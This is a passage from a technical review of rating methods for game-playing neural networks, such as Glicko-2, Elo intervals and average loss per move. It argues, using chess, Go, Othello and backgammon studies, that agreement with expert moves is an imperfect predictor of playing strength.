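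Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, 300 in total. The network received a text record of the game so far and wrote the next move. Nothing restricted it to legal moves, but it lost the game if five attempts produced no legal move. The team repeated the test at several sampling temperatures and converted the results to ratings with Glicko-2, the system Lichess uses. Glicko-2 extends Elo with a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. The rating plus or minus two deviations gives a 95% interval.

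This interval probably understates the uncertainty. If the true strength of Stockfish level 3 is 40 points below 1842, all 100 games against it push ChessFormer's rating too high, and playing more games would not correct the error. Comparisons between temperatures are fairly safe because the same error affects all of them. Comparisons with human players are less certain, although the reported gaps of about 200 to 500 points are too large for a 40-point error to explain.

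### The Allie test and skill calibration error

Zhang and colleagues instead built Allie to be an even match for anyone, from a beginner to a grandmaster. Over several weeks, 2,412 people on Lichess played 7,483 blitz games against Maia* and the four versions of Allie. The version that drew moves from its probabilities had its rating input set to match each opponent's rating. The players knew they were facing a bot, which may have affected how they played.

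To measure how evenly matched each system was, the team grouped its games into bins by the human player's rating, each 200 points wide. They worked out a performance rating for the system in each bin by taking the average rating of the people it faced and adding the difference that FIDE's table gives for its score. The skill calibration error of a bin B is the distance between the two:

SCE(B) = |system's performance rating in B − average human rating in B|.

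Suppose a system scores 64% against people whose ratings average 1500. The table converts 64% to +102, so the system performed at 1602 and its error is 102. If it scores 43% against people whose ratings average 1900, the table converts that to −50, and the error is 50. Over these two bins, the mean error is 76 and the maximum is 102. A low error shows that a system is well matched to its opponents, but it doesn't show that the system is strong, since a program that beat everyone would have a very large error.

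Because the formula takes the absolute value, chance can only raise the error of a perfectly matched system. If the 7,483 games were spread evenly over the five systems and over eight bins from 1000 to 2600, each system would have about 187 games per bin. Even a perfectly matched system would then show a mean error of about 20 Elo, or a little less with draws. The best version of Allie had a mean error of 49 Elo, some of which is probably noise.

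### How the choice of opponents can mislead

A rating measures strength only relative to the group of players who produced it. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network reached 2895 on Lichess against people but only 2299 against bots. They suggest three possible reasons. People resign lost positions while bots play on, which gives the network more chances to spoil a win. People and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on quite the same scale. Bots may also be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues did not determine which reason matters most.

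A Lichess rating therefore needs a note on who the opponents were. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that its network has a blitz rating of 1493 and is better than 51% of Lichess players. The rating comes from 55 games, only 13% of them against people. If this network also does worse against bots than against people, its true standing among human players is higher than reported.

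A system's rating can also depend on the test. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for its model, Queen, on a scale tied to Lichess. Badanin measured a version of Queen at 2354 in 200 games against Stockfish. The two scales are different, and the higher rating comes from 32 games, a sample small enough that the margin of error alone could be more than 100 points.

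An opponent that is much weaker or stronger gives little information. Raising a score from 50% to 51% adds 7 Elo, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds 122, so a few lucky games can change an extreme rating a lot. Badanin played 1,000 games between Stockfish at 2000 and Matilda, which uses a full-strength engine to help choose its moves. Matilda's rating was 3009, with an interval from 2906 to 3287. The interval for Otter, which is close to Stockfish's level, ran only from 2002 to 2041. A score of 0% or 100% has no finite rating. One of Queen's rivals lost all 32 of its games, which shows that it was weaker than its opponents but not by how much.

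Elo also assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength, so if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. Badanin's results contradict this. Otter's rating of 2021, measured against Stockfish, corresponds to a score of about 53%. One of Badanin's own networks scored about 35% against Stockfish, which gives it a rating of 1890. Based on those ratings, the network should have scored about 32% against Otter, but it scored 56%.

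Badanin then fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to all 64,746 games in the study, which put this network at 2006 and Otter at 1972. The combined fit is better evidence than games against one engine, but it is also biased, because the outside networks never played each other and their ratings depend entirely on their results against Stockfish and Badanin's networks.

Human results also contain such cycles. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) examined a billion games and found that cycles are most common at middling ratings, where most players are. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that the more general problem is the assumption that rating gaps add up. Even if A reliably beats B and B reliably beats C, the gap between A and C may not equal the sum of the other two gaps.

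Finally, a system can have a high average result and still have a weakness that its usual opponents never exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. These programs won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, without playing Go well themselves. KataGo's developer later added examples of such attacks to its training, but in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new attacker still won 56% of its games, even against a version that searched very deeply. Evaluators can report a system's worst result against any opponent alongside its average, as some StarCraft researchers do.

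### Engines, earlier versions and people

Games against people are the most direct way to place a system on the human scale. *Mixture of Masters* calls them the gold standard but notes that they are slow and expensive to collect, and that the people who choose to play an unknown bot may not be typical. Human opponents are also useful for testing an imitation system because they make the kinds of mistakes it saw in training. A weakened engine makes artificial mistakes, which the system may be better or worse at punishing than human ones.

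Engines are cheap and always available as opponents, and other researchers can repeat a test against one if they know the exact settings, but often they don't. *Mixture of Masters* reviewed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated a rating. No two of those used the same combination of rating system, opponents and number of games, and many left out details such as the hardware or the engine's settings.

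Games against earlier versions of the same system are useful for tracking progress. The opponents are close in strength, which makes the results informative, and the games run quickly. Badanin could play 12,000 games between networks in ten minutes on four graphics processors, about five times faster than against Stockfish. However, versions of one system tend to share weaknesses, and a tournament among them has no natural rating scale.

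*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) shows that absolute ratings can be misleading. It describes a tournament between versions of one chess network, with an outside engine to fix the rating scale. The full network was rated 2268 when every player was greedy. When the versions sampled their moves at random and only the outside engine stayed greedy, the engine won nearly every game and the full network's rating fell to 1367. The paper therefore treats only the order of the versions and the gaps between their ratings as meaningful. Including several outside opponents of similar strength would make the ratings easier to compare with those from other studies.

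## How well agreement predicts strength in board-game programs

Agreement with experts predicts playing strength well among networks of similar design that learned by the same method, from the same games, with the same inputs. It is much less reliable for comparing systems that differ in these respects, where the system that matches experts less often is sometimes hundreds of Elo points stronger. Most of the evidence comes from programs built between 1989 and 2020, which newer programs have since surpassed.

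### Go networks of different sizes

Maddison and colleagues tested the link directly by training five Go networks of different sizes and having each one play against GnuGo, a traditional search program. They set the rank input to 9 dan, and the networks played greedily. In the table, a filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies all over the board, so more filters make a larger network. The last column gives the rating difference calculated from each win rate with the Elo formula.

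| Network | Agreement | Wins against GnuGo | Elo relative to GnuGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% | −581 |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% | +84 |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% | +293 |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% | +501 |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% | +616 |

The network with higher agreement won more often in every case. The relationship is also close to a straight line on the Elo scale. From 37.5% to 54.5% agreement, each extra percentage point went with 63 to 65 Elo. The final step looks steeper, at 115 Elo for 0.7 points, but scores this lopsided make ratings imprecise. The standard errors on the last two ratings are about 40 and 60 Elo, so the difference could easily be chance.

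These five networks differ only in size. A larger network probably gets better at everything that can be learned from the games, including the moves that decide them, which would explain why agreement predicts strength so well here.

### Othello

Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2017), in *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar relationship in Othello, a game in which players capture discs on an 8 × 8 board by trapping them between their own. They trained networks on the moves from 119,339 French tournament games. The networks then played, without looking ahead, against 13 earlier programs that look one move ahead and against Edax, a strong open-source program that was also limited to looking one move ahead. Each match had 2,000 games, two from each of 1,000 opening positions.

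Twelve of the networks differed only in their number of layers and in how the team prepared the training data, for example by removing duplicate positions or adding rotated copies. Their agreement ranged from 55.1% to 60.5%, and their average score against the 13 programs ranged from 77.9% to 93.1%. A straight line fitted to the published figures has an r² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit), with the score rising 2.7 percentage points for each percentage point of agreement.

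Liskowski and colleagues fitted lines relating score to agreement for networks with between 57% and 64% agreement. Each additional percentage point of agreement corresponded to 1.7 more points of score against the 13 programs and 3.4 more against Edax. They report r² values of 0.997 and 0.999, but these are hard to reconcile with the results of the five networks they tested more closely, which had different designs. One with 61.9% agreement scored 79.0% against Edax, while another with 62.2% scored 88.1%. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance in matches of 2,000 games. For these five networks alone, r² against Edax is about 0.47.

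The highest agreement in the study, 64.0%, came from averaging the outputs of ten networks. This combination scored 87.6% against Edax, almost the same as the 87.5% scored by a single network with 62.7% agreement. At a rate of 3.4 points of score per point of agreement, the combination should have scored over four points higher than the single network. Liskowski and colleagues suggest that the result may be an outlier, or that raising agreement above about 63% no longer improves the score.

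### AlphaGo's policy networks

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap, was first trained to imitate moves from 28.4 million positions in games between strong amateurs on the KGS server. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports both agreement and strength for a dozen versions of the imitation network. The table shows seven of them, each playing without search against the version with 192 filters.

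| Version | Agreement | Wins | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 54.6% | 36% | −100 |
| 192 filters | 55.4% | 50% | 0 |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 67% | +123 |
| 256 filters, averaged over 8 orientations | 57.0% | 69% | +139 |
| 192 filters, stone positions only | 47.6% | 25% | −191 |
| 192 filters, positions and move history | 54.7% | 30% | −147 |
| 192 filters, positions, history and liberties | 54.7% | 38% | −85 |

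In the first three rows, strength again rises with agreement, but more steeply. An increase of 1.3 points in agreement went with a gain of 223 Elo, or about 170 Elo per point, compared with about 64 in the study by Maddison and colleagues. So even where agreement ranks networks correctly, the rate from one study can't be used to estimate differences in Elo in another.

Silver and colleagues also plotted agreement on the training games against the win rate of the complete program, including search. They concluded that small improvements in agreement led to large improvements in strength. However, the complete program won at similar rates with the finished networks of 128, 192 and 256 filters (53%, 50% and 55%), probably because larger networks take longer to run during search.

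The fourth row is relevant to the Othello result. Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change what the position means, so the team could run the network on all eight orientations and average the answers. This raised agreement by 1.1 points but wins by only two. In both games, averaging several predictions improved agreement but did little for strength. The apparent limit in Othello may therefore have more to do with averaging than with the 63% figure. Perhaps averaging mainly helps predict which of several equally good moves a person chose, though neither team tested this.

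The last three rows show the effect of changing the inputs. Adding the move history raised agreement by 7.1 points but raised strength by only about 44 Elo. Then adding each group's liberties (the empty points next to it, which determine how close it is to capture) raised strength by about 62 Elo, while agreement stayed at 54.7%. A developer who chose inputs by agreement alone would have seen no reason to add the liberties.

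### Comparing networks from different teams

Maddison and colleagues' results table includes their own networks and some from outside, such as the eight-layer network from Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014). That network matched 44.4% of expert moves and won 86% of its games against GnuGo. On the straight line that fits the other networks, 44.4% agreement corresponds to a win rate of only about 30%. A smaller network by Clark and Storkey had 36.8% agreement and won 71% of its games, while Maddison and colleagues' smallest network had 37.5% agreement and won 3.4%.

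The win rates are roughly comparable because both teams' programs played the same version and level of GnuGo under Chinese rules. The agreement figures are less comparable because the teams tested on different selections of games, and Clark and Storkey deliberately left earlier moves out of the input.

AlphaGo's results give a rough idea of how much this omission mattered. There, move history raised agreement by 7.1 points. Adding that to Clark and Storkey's 44.4% gives 51.5%, for which the line predicts a win rate of 86%, the same as their network achieved. Such a close match must be partly luck, because the correction comes from a different network trained on different games. Still, the missing input could account for most of the discrepancy.

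Earlier Go move predictors could match many human moves and still play weakly. Clark and Storkey describe systems built from hand-made features, often including the distance to the previous move. The most accurate matched 41% of strong amateurs' moves, but its developers said that it did not make a strong player. The Go program GnuGo consistently beat some of these systems.

The choice of experts also affects agreement. Clark and Storkey trained the same network design on amateur games from KGS and, separately, on professional games, then tested each network on the kind of games it was trained on. The amateur-trained network had the higher agreement, 44.4% against 41.1%, so professional moves seem to be harder to predict. Against GnuGo, the amateur-trained network won 86% of games under Chinese rules and 85% under Japanese rules, while the professional-trained network won 87% and 91%. With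 200 games per match, these differences are not conclusive, but the network with lower agreement was at least as strong.

The table also includes a 6-dan player on Maddison and colleagues' team, who predicted 52% of the moves and won every game against GnuGo. In AlphaGo's 2016 tournament, programs with a 6-dan rank on KGS were about 1,500 Elo above GnuGo. If he was typical of that rank, he was roughly 900 Elo stronger than the 12-layer network, although the two matched expert moves at similar rates. His 52% measures how well he guessed other people's moves, whereas in his own games he could read ahead and play whatever he thought was best.

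The most striking figures come from Darkforest, a family of Go programs from Facebook. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) reports 57.1% agreement with expert moves, about two points above the 55.2% of Maddison and colleagues' network. The best Darkforest program won 72.6% of its games against Pachi, a search program that simulated 100,000 games before each move. Maddison and colleagues' network had won 11.0% of its games against Pachi.

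Those two improvements came from different networks, however. The network that reached 57.1% used the standard inputs and was tested on KGS games. The program that won 72.6% of its games had extra inputs, learned from professional games, and was trained to predict the next three moves instead of one. The first Darkforest program is the closest match to the 57.1% network, because it learned from KGS games to predict a single move. It won 27.3% of its games, a gain of about 190 Elo for 1.9 points of agreement. The changes in data and training added about 340 more. Even the smaller gain is approximate, because the two teams played different versions of Pachi.

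Training networks to predict three moves instead of one seems to have been one of the more useful changes. In a separate test against a weaker setting of Pachi, networks trained to predict two or three moves won 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those trained to predict only one. They were still imitating people, but each training example contained more information about the plan behind a move.

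Tian and Zhu doubted that agreement was a sensitive measure of strength. They built a small, fast predictor to play out games during search. It matched 25.1% of expert moves, slightly more than the 24.2% that AlphaGo's equivalent matched on a different set of games, but it worked less well in their program than the hand-written rules from Pachi, another Go program. Their explanation was that some moves matter much more than others.

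### Training on results instead of expert moves

A change in the training objective can weaken the link between agreement with expert moves and playing strength even further. The earliest clear case is in backgammon, where Tesauro's Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games and his later program TD-Gammon learned by playing itself. TD-Gammon estimated the outcome of the game from each position, then adjusted that estimate towards the one it made a move later, or towards the actual result when the game ended.

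*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) reports that self-play backgammon networks with no built-in knowledge except the rules surpassed comparable networks trained on a large set of expert examples. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that after 200,000 games against itself, a network given only the checker positions was about as strong as Neurogammon, which was trained on expert examples and had hand-made inputs for important expert concepts. When Tesauro added those inputs to the self-play network, it became much stronger than Neurogammon. The first full version of TD-Gammon lost to three world-class players by an average of only a quarter of a point per game over 51 games.

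TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. TD-Gammon instead split the two checkers at the back. A magazine published TD-Gammon's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the move and did well, and by 1995 nearly all experts played it. TD-Gammon's move would have counted as a miss in a test on expert games from 1990 and as a match in a test on games from 1995, even though the program would have been equally strong in both.

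Systems that learn from game results are trained to predict the winner, but accurate predictions don't guarantee good moves either. Tesauro gives the example of two moves with true winning chances of 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates these as 0.842 and 0.843 is almost exactly right about both but chooses the worse move, though this lowers its chance of winning by only 0.006. Another network, with estimates of 0.719 and 0.621, chooses the better move despite being badly wrong about both.

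AlphaGo's developers changed the training objective partway through, from matching expert moves to winning games. They trained a copy of the imitation network by self-play, making moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. After a day, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, a difference of at least 240 Elo, but the original worked better inside AlphaGo's search.

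Part of that 80% may come from how the networks chose their moves. The reinforcement-learned network drew each move at random from its probabilities. If the imitation network did the same, it would have lost some games through unlikely moves that it would have avoided by always choosing its most probable move.

Reinforcement learning clearly helped, but results against Pachi do not settle by how much. The reinforcement-learned network won 85% of its games against Pachi running 100,000 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues contrast this with the 11% won by the earlier network of Maddison and colleagues, but Silver and colleagues' own imitation network is a fairer comparison. Without search, it won 55% of its games in a tournament where Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move. The gain from reinforcement learning was therefore probably smaller than the contrast between 85% and 11% suggests.

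### AlphaGo Zero and its human-trained counterpart

AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, started from random play and used no human games. For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Each network had two outputs, one for the next move and one for the likely winner. The table shows how well the two networks predicted the moves and winners of professional games that neither had trained on.

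| Network | Training time | Agreement with professionals | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks | 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks | 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network matched 60.4% of moves in held-out KGS games, more than any earlier system. The self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, the self-taught player matched professionals' moves 5.3 percentage points less often than the human-trained network did, but it was better at predicting who would win their games.

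Both players used search, which relies on the network's estimate of who is winning, so the match tested those estimates as well as the choice of moves. When training on human games, the team had given the estimate only a hundredth of its usual weight to keep the network from memorising results. Some of the self-taught player's advantage probably came from better estimates.

Ratings without search suggest that the self-taught network was also better at choosing moves. AlphaGo Zero's larger network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move. The original AlphaGo's imitation network was rated 1,517 without search in the 2016 tournament, and the later study tied its ratings to that scale. The gap of about 1,500 Elo is due partly to a newer and much deeper network design, not only to training on results.

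Another experiment in the same study compared separate networks for moves and winners with a single network that did both. Merging them slightly lowered agreement with professionals but added about 600 Elo. Silver and colleagues attribute the gain partly to faster computation and more to learning both tasks together. The result is limited evidence about imitation, because all the networks in the experiment learned from AlphaGo Zero's games and played with search. The experiment also tested a newer type of network, which increased agreement and added more than 600 Elo.

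### Programs that search

The Othello study has one of the clearest cases in which the player with higher agreement was the weaker one. Liskowski and colleagues played their best single network, which had 62.7% agreement and did not search, against Edax searching up to five plies ahead.

| Edax's search depth | Edax's agreement | Edax's score against the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 47.9% | 12.5% |
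| 2 plies | 53.3% | 40.6% |
| 3 plies | 55.2% | 65.3% |
| 4 plies | 59.8% | 80.2% |
| 5 plies | 59.7% | 89.7% |

Edax matched the network's strength when searching between two and three plies deep, where it chose the expert's move about 54% of the time. At equal strength, their agreement with experts differed by eight or nine percentage points. Edax's agreement rose with its strength up to four plies, but the fifth ply added about 130 Elo without increasing agreement.

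Chess engines matched people even less often in the Maia study by McIlroy-Young and colleagues. Stockfish chose the human's move 33% to 41% of the time, and Leela, an open-source program that learns by self-play like AlphaGo Zero, did so at most 46% of the time. The best Maia network reached 52.9%, although both engines at full strength would beat it easily.

The players in these tests were amateurs rated between 1100 and 1999, so an engine often failed to match their move because it had found a better one. The gap in matching accuracy narrowed on games by players rated up to 2500, but the best Maia network stayed about five percentage points ahead.

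Agreement rose with strength across five versions of Leela, even though none had trained on human moves. From weakest to strongest, they matched 26.3%, 31.4%, 37.1%, 40.2% and 46.0% of moves in the rating band where each agreed most. Stockfish's agreement did not rise steadily with strength. It matched 39.1% of moves when it searched one ply ahead but only 35.4% at five plies, and the versions that searched 11, 13 and 15 plies had almost the same agreement despite clear differences in strength.

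The engines did not agree much with each other either. Stockfish at 15 plies and the strongest Leela were both far better than any player in the test games, yet they chose the same move in only 47% of positions.

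## Why some disagreements cost nothing and others lose the game

When a policy chooses a different move from the expert's, the
choice can lose the game in one position and have no effect on the result in another. This is a large part of why a system that agrees with experts more often can be the weaker player. Working out how individual moves contribute to the result shows which disagreements matter.

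### From single moves to a result

Suppose an expert and a learner each play many games against the same opponent, who always chooses moves in the same way. Now imagine a series of players that combine the expert and the learner. The first uses the expert for every move. The second uses the learner for the first move and the expert for the rest. The third uses the learner for the first two moves, and so on until the learner plays the whole game.

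Neighbours in this series play identically until they reach one particular decision. There, one leaves the move to the expert and the other leaves it to the learner, and the expert plays the rest of the game in both cases. The difference between their expected results is therefore the average cost of the learner's move at that decision. Let V(s) be the expected result when the expert takes over in position s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected result when the player makes move a in s and the expert takes over afterwards. The cost of the move, judged by the expert's continuation, is

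c(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a).

Adding up the differences along the whole series gives

expert's expected result − learner's expected result = E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the sum covers the learner's decisions in one game and E is the average over the learner's games. Take a game of only four decisions in which the expert would score 60%. If the mixed players that hand over after one, two and three moves score 59%, 59% and 41%, and the learner alone scores 40%, the four moves cost 1, 0, 18 and 1 percentage points. The total is 20, which is the gap between the expert and the learner.

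This identity is the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for never-ending processes where later rewards count for less. They state it using a move's advantage, which is its cost with the sign reversed.

A disagreement can improve the expected result if the learner finds a better move than the expert usually plays. Suppose the expert plays A 60% of the time, with an expected result of 52%, and B 40% of the time, with an expected result of 47%. The expert's average is 50%, so A gains 2 points relative to that average and B loses 3. Weighted by how often the expert plays each move, these differences always average to zero.

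The lemma holds for any two players, so a perfect player can replace the expert. The cost of a move is then the expected result lost by playing it instead of the best move, and it is never negative. This is what "cost" usually means, and it is what chess engines estimate.

Unlike the sum in the lemma, agreement counts every mismatch as 1, however much harm it does, and uses positions from experts' games rather than those the learner reaches. Counting mismatches equally can by itself rank two policies in the wrong order.

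### Two policies with 40 decisions each

Suppose two hypothetical policies each make 40 decisions per game. For simplicity, the expert always plays the same move in a given position, so a policy loses nothing by matching it. A miss is a decision where the policy chooses a different move from the expert.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50% | 58% |
| Misses per game | 20 | 16.8 |
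| Cost of a routine miss | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Serious errors per game | none | one, costing 30 points |
| Total cost per game | 4.0 points | 33.2 points |
| Average cost per decision | 0.10 points | 0.83 points |

If the expert scores 50% against some opponent, A scores 46% and B scores about 17%. B agrees with the expert more often than A does, but is about 250 Elo weaker than A.

The total damage to a system's score is the number of misses multiplied by the average damage per miss, and agreement measures only the number of misses. If more training removed B's serious error from half of its games, B's score would rise by 15 points but its agreement would rise by only 1.25 points, because the change affects an average of half a decision out of 40 per game. B could gain the same 1.25 points of agreement by matching one more routine move in every second game, but its score would rise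 by only 0.1 points.

### Several moves can be equally good

Many failures to match an expert's move do little harm because the position offers several good moves. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011), which rates players by the quality of their moves instead of their results, gives the example of a position in which the five best moves are about equal and the sixth is much worse. Around 20% of players should choose each of the five, so even the best predictor would miss about 80% of the time, and almost all of those misses would be harmless.

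*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studies chess positions with six pieces or fewer, where the result of perfect play is known. Programmers found these results by working backwards from the end of the game and stored them in tables called tablebases. The paper defines a blunder as a move that worsens the result the player could have forced, for example by turning a win into a draw. Its data cover 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on an internet server and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players, excluding positions that were already lost.

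In both collections, positions where exactly one legal move was a blunder were especially common, as were positions where all but one were blunders. Suppose the expert avoids blundering in a position with 20 legal moves. If only one move is a blunder, a policy can choose any of 18 other moves without giving away the result. If 19 are blunders, any move other than the expert's loses at least half a point against perfect play. An agreement score counts a mismatch the same in both positions.

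A position can have several equally good moves, which people sometimes overlook when they interpret agreement rates. The blogger Gavin argued that professionals must choose a suboptimal move at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero is far stronger than any human and agrees with them on only about half of moves. That follows only if each position has a single best move. By the same reasoning, Stockfish and the strongest Leela network, both superhuman, disagree in more than half of positions, so at least one of them would be making a mistake in every position where they disagree. One move may well be slightly better than the other in many of these positions, but we can't tell from disagreement alone how many, or how large the differences are.

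*Chessformer* includes networks trained to predict the moves that Leela, a superhuman chess engine, chose in games against itself. The maximum possible accuracy was well below 100%, partly because Leela's choices involve some randomness and partly because many positions have several best moves.

Haworth, Biswas and Regan (2015) note in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment* that officials can look for cheats among players who match an engine unusually often, but that a cheat can easily lower that rate without playing much worse. The cheat would presumably do this by taking the engine's second choice whenever it is about as good. One remedy is equal-value matching, which counts any move the engine rates joint best as a match. However, a slightly worse move still counts the same as a losing one.

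### Copying the expert's mistakes

Agreement also rises when a policy repeats the expert's errors. Suppose an expert makes two mistakes in 40 decisions, and each loses 10 points. A policy that copies every move has 100% agreement and scores the same as the expert, while one that corrects those two moves and copies the rest has 95% agreement and scores about 20 points more.

Networks trained on human games learn to predict mistakes. McIlroy-Young and colleagues grouped moves by how much each one reduced the human player's probability of winning. All the models predicted good moves better than bad ones, but the Maia networks predicted human moves better than Leela at almost every level of quality, including large blunders. Predicting blunders is useful in a program meant to behave like a person, but the agreement it adds is worthless or harmful in a program meant to win.

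Choosing stronger demonstrators reduces the problem, since the overall blunder rate in Anderson and colleagues' data fell smoothly as ratings rose. But some endgame positions came up thousands of times, often enough to compare players of different ratings in the same position, and in several of these, higher-rated players blundered more often. In the examples shown, the player to move had a forced win and could at worst turn it into a draw, so there was no long-term reason to give up the win. An accurate imitator of the stronger players would blunder in these positions more often than an accurate imitator of the weaker ones.

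### A few positions can decide the result

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) formally define positions in which the exact choice hardly matters. A position is non-critical if a large set of actions each reduce the expected return by at most ε/H, where H is the effective length of the task and ε is a small number, and the remaining actions reduce it by clearly more. A policy that took an action from the large set at all H steps would lose at most ε in total. In a critical position, few actions are good enough. For example, a robot can cross an open room by many routes, but it has to steer precisely through a narrow doorway.

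Kumar and colleagues prove that some methods that learn from recorded rewards can outperform imitation when a task has only about one critical position per attempt. In the many non-critical positions, the rewards show which actions are good enough, while an imitator still learns to reproduce the expert's particular choice. The proof assumes that the data covers every situation well, so the result may not hold for ordinary data, but it does show an inefficiency in learning to match every decision equally closely.

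In chess, the gap in value between the best move and the second-best varies widely. *Statistical analysis of chess games* (Barthelemy, 2023) found that in many games, for both humans and engines, the frequency of a gap of size Δ falls roughly as Δ^−1.8. Under that law, gaps of 1 to 10 pawns are about six times rarer than gaps of 0.1 to 1 pawn, but because they are ten times larger, they contribute about 1.6 times as much to the sum of all gaps. Barthelemy calls the moments with very large gaps tipping points and concludes that they largely determine the outcome.

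A large gap doesn't always lead to a mistake, though. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that every model matched human moves more often as the gap grew, because the only good move is often an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece. An imitator loses the most in positions where the right move is both necessary and hard to find.

Anderson and colleagues measured how quickly errors multiply as good moves become scarce. They define a position's blunder potential, β, as the share of legal moves that are blunders. A simple model assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, which gives a blunder rate of

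β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs, who were playing very fast games, and c ≈ 100 for the top players. The formula then gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The fitted curves are approximate, but the observed differences were also very large. Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 20 percentage points increased the blunder rate more than an extra 600 rating points reduced it. Players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90% of moves were wrong than players rated 1200 did when 30% were wrong. A policy can therefore have high average agreement even if it is poor at the small share of decisions that determine most games.

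### Average loss per move

An evaluator with access to a reliable engine can measure the cost of a policy's moves directly. For each held-out position sₙ, the engine estimates the value of the best move and of the policy's move aₙ, and the evaluator averages the difference:

average loss = (1/N) Σ [V*(sₙ) − Q*(sₙ, aₙ)].

V* and Q* are the values when both sides play as well as possible from then on. The measure does not penalize a different but equally good move, gives no credit for copying a blunder, and heavily penalizes a move that loses the game. The experts' own average loss on the same positions is a natural baseline. If the policy's loss is lower, it is choosing better moves on average than the experts did in those positions, even if it often disagrees with them.

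Regan and Haworth calculated agreement and average loss for human players, using the engine Rybka 3 as the expert. They used tournament games between players of nearly equal rating, searched each position to a reported depth of 13 plies, and left out the first eight turns and any position where one side led by more than three pawns. The table shows some of their results for games from 2006 to 2009. The last column is the average loss divided by the share of moves that did not match Rybka's.

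| Players' rating | Agreement with Rybka | Average loss per move | Average loss per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 | 0.24 |
| 1800 | 45.4% | 0.122 | 0.22 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 | 0.21 |
| 2200 | 48.3% | 0.092 | 0.18 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 | 0.15 |
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 | 0.13 |

Agreement and average loss both follow the ratings closely, but most of the improvement comes from misses that lose less. Between ratings of 1600 and 2700, the share of misses falls by 23%, while the average loss per miss falls by 47%, which agreement doesn't measure. Players at each level faced different positions, which could explain part of the change.

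The losses in the table are in pawns, adjusted for how far ahead one side is. Regan and Haworth found that players lose more value per move when one side is well ahead, probably in part because small differences then matter less to them. They therefore weight each small change in value by 1/(1 + x), where x is the size of the advantage in pawns. Dropping from a one-pawn lead to equality counts as 0.69, but dropping from a four-pawn lead to a three-pawn lead counts as only 0.22. McIlroy-Young and colleagues deal with the same problem by converting each engine evaluation into the share of human games won from positions with that evaluation. They call a move a blunder if it lowers the winning probability by at least 10 percentage points. Reporting the blunder rate alongside the average loss would help distinguish a policy that makes many tiny errors from one that makes a few disastrous ones.

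Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, turns average loss into a rating on the Elo scale:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average loss.

Reducing average error by 0.01 pawns per move corresponds to a gain of about 154 rating points. Regan argues that move quality offers a much larger sample than results, since 50 games contain about 1,500 decisions. But the gain in precision seems small. For one elite tournament with 1,636 analysed moves, Regan's wider interval runs from 2612 to 2843, or about ±115 points, while fifty results without draws would give about ±99. The gain is probably small because a few large errors make up much of the total, so the moves hold less information than their number suggests.

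The advantage is greater for a trained policy, because an evaluator can compute the policy's average loss on hundreds of thousands of stored positions without playing any games, and the result doesn't depend on an opponent's strength.

### The need for a trusted evaluator

The accuracy of average loss depends on the engine that calculates it. Haworth and colleagues point out that engine evaluations are best estimates, that they change with search depth, and that different engines can report different losses for the same moves. Engines also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it seems. A shallow search can miss the flaw in a tempting move that loses many moves later, and a system trained to imitate people may be especially likely to play such moves because people play them too.

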